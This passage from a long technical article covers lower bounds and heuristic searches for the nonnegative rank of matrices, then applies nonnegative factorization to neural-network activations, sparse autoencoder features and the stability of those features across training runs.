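2. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, looks for a table below X whose weighted sum under these weights exceeds one.
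3. If it finds such a table, the program adds it to the list.

Take the 5-by-5 matrix of squared distances (i − j)². At the start, the program considers only tables with a single positive entry. The best weights are then 1/X(i, j), and the weighted sum of X is 20, the number of positive entries. Rows 4 and 5 and columns 1 and 2 are enough to refute these weights:

```
 X:   9   4        R:   9   4
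     16   9            16  7.11
```

R has rank one and lies below X, but its weighted sum is 3.79. Each new constraint can only lower the total, which settles at 4.186 after about three seconds.

The second step takes most of the effort because R is made up of products of unknowns, which makes the problem nonconvex. Gurobi bounds each product with linear inequalities and tightens them by splitting the ranges of the unknowns into smaller and smaller pieces. At any point, it has an upper limit on the weighted sum of any table below X. Dividing the weights by this limit makes them admissible, which gives a valid lower bound even before the program finishes.

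### One matrix, four bounds

The 5-by-5 distance matrix shows how far apart the four bounds can be.

The entries at (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1) form a fooling set of size three. A fooling set of size four would lie in four different rows and columns and need a separate zero for each of its six pairs. Those four rows contain only four zeros, so no such set exists.

Covering the positive entries takes four rectangles, as Sperner's theorem implies.

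Hyperplane separation gives a bound of two. Weights of one on the two corner entries that equal 16, with very negative weights on the diagonal, achieve this. No block that avoids the diagonal contains both corners, so α is one and the bound is 32/16. No other weights do better, because the matrix is a sum of 32 blocks of ones that avoid the diagonal. Each block has a weight of at most α, so the bound is at most 32/16. Baeckelant and colleagues used this argument to prove that hyperplane separation gives exactly two for equally spaced distance matrices of every size, although the nonnegative rank of these matrices grows without limit.

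The self-scaled bound is 4.186, so the nonnegative rank is at least five. The trivial factorization has five features, and that settles the value.

For the 11-by-11 distance matrix, the program placed the self-scaled bound between 6.0036177 and 6.0036182, so the nonnegative rank is at least seven. Folding the line twice gives a factorization with seven features, so the nonnegative rank is exactly seven. A geometric bound of Gillis and Glineur had already shown that the rank is at least seven, because it gives seven for the 10-by-10 submatrix. None of the other three bounds in the comparison reaches seven.

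The following table compares the bounds on other matrices from Baeckelant and colleagues' benchmark. The solids and the 14-gon stand for their slack matrices, and the 24-cell is a regular four-dimensional polytope. In *Computing Lower Bounds on the Non-negative Rank via SAT Solvers*, Engel, Kalinowski and Schymura (2026) computed the rectangle covering bound for the icosidodecahedron, a solid with 20 triangular and 12 pentagonal faces.

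| Matrix | Size | Fooling set | Rectangles | Hyperplane | Self-scaled | Time for self-scaled | Nonnegative rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances, 11 points | 11 × 11 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 6.004 | 7 hours | 7 |
| Distances, 12 points | 12 × 12 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 6.219 | 5 days | 7 |
| Regular 14-gon | 14 × 14 | 4 | 7 | 3.06 | 7.314 | 4 days | 8 |
| Cuboctahedron | 12 × 14 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 7.800 | 25 minutes | 8 |
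| Dodecahedron | 20 × 12 | 6 | 9 | 3.82 | 8.400 | 98 minutes | 9 |
| 24-cell | 24 × 24 | 8 | 12 | 5.6 | 10.667 | 27 hours | 12 |
| Icosidodecahedron | 30 × 32 | 6 | 11 | 3.71 | 10.243 | 22 days | 11 or 12 |

Hyperplane separation is the weakest bound in every row, despite its success with matchings. The self-scaled bound is best for the distance matrices and the polygon, where there are few zeros and the sizes of the entries matter most. For the 24-cell, the rectangle covering bound is stronger even after rounding up.

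### Refined rectangles and open cases

Engel and colleagues used a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment, to test whether t rectangles can cover the positive entries. For the icosidodecahedron, the solver found a cover with 11 rectangles in six minutes but took about 17 days to prove that ten are too few.

They also computed a refined bound that Oelze, Vandaele and Weltge had proposed in 2014. It adds a condition wherever

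X(i, j)X(k, l) > X(i, l)X(k, j).

At least two rectangles must then contain one or both of the entries (i, j) and (k, l). If only one table R in a factorization were positive at either entry, R would equal X at both. Since R has rank one, R(i, l)R(k, j) would equal the left-hand side, X(i, j)X(k, l), so R would be larger than X at (i, l) or (k, j).

Engel and colleagues used this bound to determine that the regular polygons with 17 to 20 corners each have extension complexity nine. Baeckelant and colleagues had listed these cases as eight or nine in May 2026. Given the older bounds in that list, the smallest regular polygon whose extension complexity is still unknown is the 25-gon, for which it is nine or ten.

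The nonnegative rank of much smaller matrices can also be difficult to determine. In the May list, the rank of the 9-by-9 distance matrix was still unresolved between six and seven. For the unique-disjointness table, with entries (1 − |a ∩ b|)² for subsets a and b of n elements, the gap between the lower and upper bounds grows quickly with n. The nonnegative rank is between 13 and 16 for n = 4, between 25 and 32 for n = 5, and between 34 and 64 for n = 6.

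Results for small n can also mislead. Baeckelant and colleagues computed how many rectangles are needed to cover the disjoint pairs in such a table while avoiding the pairs that share exactly one element. For n from 1 to 6, the numbers were 2, 3, 6, 9, 18 and 27, which match a known construction that grows like (√3)ⁿ. If the pattern had continued, it would have improved on Kaibel and Weltge's lower bound of (3/2)ⁿ. But two months later, Sergeev (2026) proved in *Upper bounds for the monotone rank of the unique disjointness matrix* that (3/2)ⁿ rectangles are enough, up to a factor polynomial in n.

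### Searching for factors

For upper bounds, the usual method is to run a local algorithm such as HALS from many random starting points. Vandaele and colleagues found that this often fails on structured matrices. Exact factorizations usually contain many zeros, so they began with sparse matrices instead of filling W and H with random numbers. They also developed two more elaborate searches:

- The rank-by-rank method starts with the best single feature and adds one feature at a time. It tries ten random candidates at each stage and keeps the best.
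- Simulated annealing repeatedly replaces two randomly chosen features and improves the result locally. Early on, it often accepts a change that makes the error larger, which lets it leave a poor local minimum.

A hybrid method passes the rank-by-rank result to simulated annealing. The table shows how many runs found a factorization with the smallest number of features known or believed to be possible.

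| Matrix | Features | Random restarts | Rank by rank | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular 16-gon | 8 | 0 of 1,000 | 143 of 150 | 118 of 150 |
| Regular 32-gon | 10 | 0 of 1,000 | 107 of 250 | 105 of 300 |
| Distances, 16 points | 8 | 0 of 1,000 | 100 of 550 | 121 of 250 |
| Distances, 32 points | 10 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 28 of 1,000 |
| Random product WH, 50 × 50 | 10 | 148 of 150 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

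The matrix in the last row is easy for every method because its ordinary rank is also ten, which certifies the result. Difficulty therefore depends on a matrix's structure as well as its size.

The searches led to the conjecture that, for 2ᵏ⁻¹ < n ≤ 2ᵏ, the extension complexity of the regular n-gon is 2k − 1 when n ≤ 3 · 2ᵏ⁻² and 2k otherwise. For every n up to 78, the hybrid method found a factorization of this size but none smaller. A later proof showed that a factorization of this size always exists, which improves on the folding bound by one for about half of all n. Whether a smaller one can exist is still open. Failing to find one does not prove that none exists, as the distance matrices with random positions showed.

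Vandaele and colleagues also found a counterexample to a conjecture, made by participants in a Dagstuhl seminar, that nonnegative ranks multiply under the Kronecker product, as ordinary ranks do. The Kronecker product of a matrix A with itself replaces each entry of A with that entry times a copy of A. In the counterexample, A is a 4-by-4 matrix of nonnegative rank four that describes one square inside another with no triangle between them. The product needs only 12 features instead of 16.

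Leplat, Nesterov and colleagues (2023) updated all the features and coefficients together in *Conic-Optimization Based Algorithms for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*. One of their methods maximises the sum of the entries of WH while keeping WH at or below X everywhere. If X has an exact factorization with the chosen number of features, the sum reaches its maximum only when WH = X. The problem is not convex, so the method solves a series of convex problems instead and may not reach the maximum.

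### What rounding does to a certificate

Vandaele and colleagues count a factorization as exact when ‖X − WH‖ is at most 10⁻⁶ times ‖X‖. They could reduce the error of every solution they found to about 10⁻¹⁶, the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic. This is strong evidence, but not proof, that X = WH has a solution. With 10,000 triangles in Moitra's example, three features would reproduce a matrix of nonnegative rank four so closely that a search with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ could wrongly give its rank as three.

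Turning a numerical solution into a proof requires finding the exact numbers that its decimals approximate. Baeckelant and colleagues did this for the four polytopes in the table of bounds. For the dodecahedron, the entries are simple expressions in the golden ratio, (1 + √5)/2. The exact factorizations have 8, 9, 12 and 12 features, which settles the nonnegative rank for the cuboctahedron, the dodecahedron and the 24-cell.

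A small numerical error can make a lower bound false once it is rounded up. The regular hexagon has a self-scaled bound of five and a nonnegative rank of five, but a computed value of 5.0000001 would round up to six. Baeckelant and colleagues therefore round up only the lower end of the interval that their program returns. For the 11-by-11 distance matrix, the interval is less than 0.000001 wide and its lower end is 6.0036, so the nonnegative rank is at least seven.

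Even so, the interval depends on Gurobi's floating-point calculations. Unlike a fooling set, the weights alone are not an easily checked certificate, because verifying them means solving the same non-convex problem again. The sum-of-squares relaxation is easier to check because its proof is an algebraic identity, but someone must first replace the solver's decimals with exact numbers.

### The sizes within reach

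The self-scaled bound is practical to compute only up to about 30 rows and 30 columns, and the limit is much lower for some matrices. The largest example, 30 by 32, took 22 days on a laptop processor. From eight points on, each additional point multiplied the computing time for distance matrices by at least four, and the step from 11 to 12 points multiplied it by 17.

The combinatorial bounds can be computed for larger matrices but may be weak. Baeckelant and colleagues computed the fooling set bound of a 240-by-240 distance matrix in an hour and obtained a value of three. Engel and colleagues determined the rectangle covering bound for regular polygons with up to 33 corners.

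Heuristic searches for factors can handle somewhat larger matrices, up to a few dozen rows and columns according to Leplat and colleagues. The hybrid method found no factorization of distance matrices that were 48 by 48 or larger. For regular polygons, it succeeded once in 1,000 runs on the 160-by-160 matrix, after about 40 hours of computing, and never on the 170-by-170 matrix.

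## 2018–2026: looking for a canonical set of nonnegative features in neural networks

A ReLU layer never outputs a negative number, so its activations over many inputs form a nonnegative matrix X, and theorems about nonnegative factorization can apply to it. Each row of X is an input, such as an image or a token (a word or part of a word), and each column is a neuron. In a factorization X = WH, each row of H is a feature, a pattern of neurons that fire together, and W records how strongly each input shows each pattern. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes CRAFT, an earlier vision method that factorizes the ReLU activations of image patches in this way.

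### Twenty-five features of an image classifier

In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) factorized the activations of the last layer before the classifier in two image networks, ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2. They treated each image class separately and used 25 features. With one row per image, a typical ResNet-34 matrix would have about 1,000 rows and 512 columns.

They first tested whether WH preserves the network's decisions. They took images that the network classified correctly, replaced X by WH, and passed the result to the classifier. With CRAFT's features, the network recognised only 40 percent of these images in the class "train". A small error in the activations can change the output a lot if the classifier gives a large weight to the direction of the error. FACE therefore adds a penalty for changing the classifier's output probabilities, and with this penalty the network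 kept every correct answer in this test.

The penalty also changes which features the method finds. For rabbits, CRAFT ranks the head as the most important feature and FACE ranks the fur of the body highest, although both methods analyse the same layer of the same network. The features therefore depend on how one measures the error, but neither factorization is exact, so this does not show that X has two exact factorizations. The choice of 25 features is also practical, since Bhusal and colleagues tried 5 to 50 and saw little improvement beyond 25.

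In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) compared networks using ten features per class. One ResNet-50 feature responded to hands lifting a barbell, and they could not predict it well from the activations of a small vision transformer. They used nonnegative factorization for the ResNets, but the transformers' activations have both signs, so for those they used semi-nonnegative factorization, which requires W but not H to be nonnegative.

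### Language models and signed features

Many language models replace ReLU with smoother functions that can output negative numbers. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) therefore applies semi-nonnegative factorization to the MLP layers, which contain the neurons, of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. It uses between 100 and 400 features and sets all but the largest entries of each to zero, so that each feature is a small group of neurons.

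To test a feature, they amplified it while the model continued the phrase "I think that", and had another model rate how clearly the text expressed the feature's concept and how fluent it was. Their features steered the text better than those of publicly available sparse autoencoders. In a separate test on GPT-2 Large, amplifying the neurons that all seven weekday features share raised the model's scores for all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to Thursday raised the score for "Thursday" by 4.5, while no other day's score rose by more than 0.6.

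Shafran and colleagues also factorized the features repeatedly, using fewer features each time. Features for single days merged into features for parts of the week, and then into a general "day of the week" feature. How specific the features are therefore depends on how many the analyst chooses.

### What changes when features may be negative

The theorems in the earlier sections require X, W and H all to be nonnegative. If H may have negative entries, the exact problem becomes easy. Let the rows of X span d dimensions, and suppose that all nonzero rows lie strictly on one side of some hyperplane through the origin. We can then rescale these rows to lie in a bounded region of a flat of dimension d − 1. Since the features may lie anywhere in this flat, we can choose them as the d corners of a simplex large enough to contain the region, so d features are enough. Otherwise, d + 1 features are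 enough, because the cone of d + 1 suitable vectors is the whole span.

The 4-by-4 matrix from 1974 needs four nonnegative features, but three signed ones suffice:

```
1 1 0 0       0 ½ ½
1 0 1 0   =   ½ ½ 0   ×   0  0  1  1
0 1 0 1       ½ 0 ½       2  0  1 -1
0 0 1 1       1 0 0       0  2 -1  1
```

The three features are the corners of a triangle around the square of data points. Any larger triangle around the square also works, so the features are not unique. Allowing negative features removes the hardness and the rank gap, but a sign condition on W alone then never determines the features of a matrix of rank two or more.

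Sparse autoencoders have the same combination of signs. In Leask and colleagues' equations, they reconstruct an activation vector as a fixed offset plus a nonnegative combination of features whose entries may have any sign. Researchers often train them on the residual stream, the vector that each transformer layer reads and adds to. Its entries also have both signs.

| Method | X | W | H | Do the earlier theorems apply? |
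|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonnegative factorization of ReLU activations | nonnegative | nonnegative | nonnegative | yes |
| Semi-nonnegative factorization of MLP activations | any sign | nonnegative | any sign | no |
| Sparse autoencoder on the residual stream | any sign | nonnegative, few positive entries per row | any sign | no |

Sparsity, the requirement that each input use only a few features, might determine an autoencoder's features. Hardness and uniqueness results for sparse features, such as the theorem of Peng and colleagues, need their own proofs.

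One could make signed activations nonnegative by giving each neuron two columns, one for its positive part and one for its negative part. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that such preprocessing may distort the structure of the activations. It can, for instance, greatly increase the rank. According to *Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for Nonlinear Matrix Decompositions* (2025), applying a ReLU to a matrix of rank three can produce an identity matrix of any size. For example, the matrix with entries 1 − (i − j)², which uses the squared distances from an earlier section, has rank at most three, with ones on the diagonal and no positive entries elsewhere. A ReLU sets the negative entries to zero and leaves the identity matrix.

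### The four questions for a million tokens

An MLP layer in a language model might have 3,072 neurons, each of which applies a ReLU to a weighted sum of 768 inputs plus a constant. Recording the neurons' activations on a million tokens gives a 1,000,000-by-3,072 matrix X.

An exact factorization exists because X = XI has 3,072 features, each a single neuron. Whether a smaller one can exist depends first on the rank of X. The rank is at most 769 before the ReLU, but the ReLU can raise it to as much as 3,072. If the rank reaches 3,072, Gaussian elimination proves that XI is minimal. A minimal factorization is then easy to find and certify, and the only remaining question is whether it is unique.

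If the rank is instead 2,000, the nonnegative rank is between 2,000 and 3,072. Deciding whether 2,000 features are enough is the equal-rank case, for which Moitra's algorithm uses up to 2r² = 8 million unknowns. X has about 3 billion entries, and raising that number to the power r² = 4 million gives a running-time bound with about 38 million digits. If the exponent were only r, the bound would still have about 19,000 digits. Even for 25 features and a 1,000-by-512 matrix, Moitra's bound has more than 3,500 digits.

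A local search might find an exact factorization with, say, 2,500 features. Proving that this number is minimal would require a lower bound of 2,500, and the rank gives only 2,000. The self-scaled bound is practical only for matrices with up to about 30 rows and columns. A fooling set of 2,500 entries would be enough, and a computer could quickly check its roughly three million pairs of entries. Sparse activations contain many zeros and so may allow large fooling sets, but someone would still have to find one. Analyzing a sample of the tokens cannot replace analyzing the full data, because the sample can need fewer features.

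With only 25 features, the factorization is almost certainly approximate. Finding the best approximation is NP-hard even for two features.

### When are the neurons the only answer?

Suppose again that X has rank 3,072 and the single neurons form a minimal factorization. This factorization is not the only minimal one if some neuron k fires only on tokens where another neuron l also fires, by the check in the section on minimal factorizations. For example, a Paris neuron that fires only when a city neuron also fires could absorb part of the city neuron.

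For neurons, this simple check is equivalent to Krone and Kubjas's rigidity test. Since H is the identity matrix, its zeros force every off-diagonal entry of D to be nonnegative. A token on which neuron k fires and neuron l does not then forces the entry in row k and column l to be zero. If every ordered pair of neurons has such a token, no other minimal factorization lies nearby. One matrix multiplication can check all 9,434,112 ordered pairs.

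Passing the test does not rule out a distant alternative. Here is a layer with three neurons that fire only in pairs:

```
1 1 0
1 0 1
0 1 1
```

For any two neurons, some input activates the first but not the second, so the test finds no other factorization near XI. But X = IX is also minimal, and its features are the three pairs of neurons. If each neuron also fired alone on some input, the single neurons would be the only minimal set of features, because those inputs would be the corners of the outer simplex.

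### More features than dimensions

Sparse autoencoders usually have many more features than the activations have dimensions. For example, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on GPT-2 activations, which have 768 dimensions. A gap between rank and nonnegative rank cannot explain this many features. The nonnegative rank can be larger than the number of dimensions the data span, but not larger than the number of columns, which here is the number of neurons.

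Superposition is the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. If 3,072 nonnegative neurons represented 10,000 concepts, the 10,000 corresponding features could not be a minimal factorization, because the nonnegative rank of the activation matrix is at most 3,072. A canonical set that large would have to come from another criterion, such as sparsity.

The two criteria can disagree. Leask and colleagues describe figures in three colours and three shapes. If a layer has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, the nine figures give a 9-by-6 matrix of zeros and ones. Its rank is five, because the three colour columns have the same sum as the three shape columns, but its nonnegative rank is six. No figure has two colours or two shapes, so a feature can combine at most one colour with one shape, and then only one figure can use it. Replacing the "blue" feature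 would therefore take three features, one each for blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles. Replacing all six single features would take nine combinations. The six single neurons are thus the only minimal set, and they form a canonical feature basis.

If the nine combinations are the features, however, each figure uses one feature instead of two. A penalty on the number of active features therefore favours the combinations, and Leask and colleagues use this to explain why larger autoencoders learn composite features. Nonnegative rank does not always favour the simple concepts either. If the layer had one neuron for each combination, X would be the 9-by-9 identity matrix, and the nine combinations would be the only minimal set of features.

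### Do separate training runs find the same features?

Leask and colleagues found evidence that small autoencoders miss features by comparing autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 features. Adding features from a larger autoencoder that a smaller one lacked usually improved the smaller one's reconstruction.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders of the same size that differed only in the random seed that sets the initial weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible. Each feature has two vectors, one that detects it and one that the autoencoder adds to the reconstruction. A feature counted as shared if both vectors gave the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions have similarity 1). Two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B shared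 30 percent of their features, and two for the smaller Pythia 160M shared 42 percent. Across nine seeds for Pythia, about 35 percent of features still appeared in only one run.

Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active features per input reduced it. Autoencoders trained with an older sparsity penalty overlapped more than those trained with the newer TopK rule, which keeps only the k largest coefficients for each input.

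Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75 percent of the others, but most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features fired on an average of 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for the stable ones, and removing them did little harm to the reconstruction. Individual unstable features differed between runs, but together they spanned similar subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often choose different bases for the same region.

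In November 2026, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reported that almost no features were stable at k = 256 after training on a billion tokens. At k = 64, statistics from a single run could predict fairly well which features would be stable.

| Study | Setting | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 features | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 32,768 features | 42% |
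| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 features, k = 64 | about 75% on average |
| *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* | k = 64 | about 64% |
| *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* | k = 128 | about 56% |

These percentages are not directly comparable. For example, Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the vectors that build the reconstruction and averaged how often each feature reappeared.

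High agreement between training runs can also be misleading. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) proposed a more stable autoencoder for vision models, which ties the features to the data. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) objects that the earlier paper's training runs began with the same dictionary, so their final features could look alike without the runs having converged from different starting points.

All of this is evidence about a training method. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the loss function, which is not convex and has many local minima. The reconstructions are also approximate, and the features can have negative entries. The disagreement therefore does not show that an exact nonnegative factorization of the activations would have several solutions. The two-triangle matrix, by contrast, has two exact factorizations, so even a perfect optimiser could return either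 one.

### Single neurons as features

Researchers turned to autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Several studies in 2026 questioned whether they do. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. In October, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and about 7 percent have two related jobs. Cammarata cautions that the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

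In the companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that activates only some groups of neurons for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in these groups to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to the model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel's author, which seem unrelated. In both cases it adds the name "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

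For a ReLU layer, using neurons as features amounts to choosing the trivial factorization X = XI. This requires no auxiliary network, so the features of a given network do not depend on a second random seed. But a neuron can be easy to interpret without belonging to a unique minimal set. Cammarata's poles correspond to splitting each signed column of X into two nonnegative columns, and the resulting columns would still have to pass the tests for minimality and uniqueness.

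inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token if the loss may rise by at most 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. The number of neurons nevertheless grew about twentyfold, so explaining a single token takes more of them in a larger model.

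### Does worst-case hardness matter for trained networks?

The hardness theorems may have little bearing on activations. Their proofs use matrices that encode logical formulas or graphs, and training may never produce anything similar. On random products WH, as we saw, simple local search almost always succeeds. The activations of real networks could be just as easy to factor without contradicting Vavasis's theorem.

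But the theorem also means that nonnegativity alone does not make the problem easy, unless P = NP. Anyone who claims that a method reliably finds a network's minimal features must therefore state a further property of the network's activations, which others should be able to check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* names separability as an assumption that makes nonnegative factorization unique. Separability has two versions, which can lead to different features. In the example with three neurons that fire only in pairs, the single neurons are the minimal set if each feature must have a neuron of its own, while the pairs are the minimal set if each feature must have an input on which it alone is active.

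For single neurons, the second version would require every neuron to fire alone on some token. The sparsity measurements make this unlikely. Even in the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, 320 neurons per layer remained active on each token after weak activations were removed. This evidence is indirect, because the model's activations can be negative. It is much more plausible that, for any two neurons, each sometimes fires without the other. This weaker condition guarantees only that no alternative factorization lies nearby.
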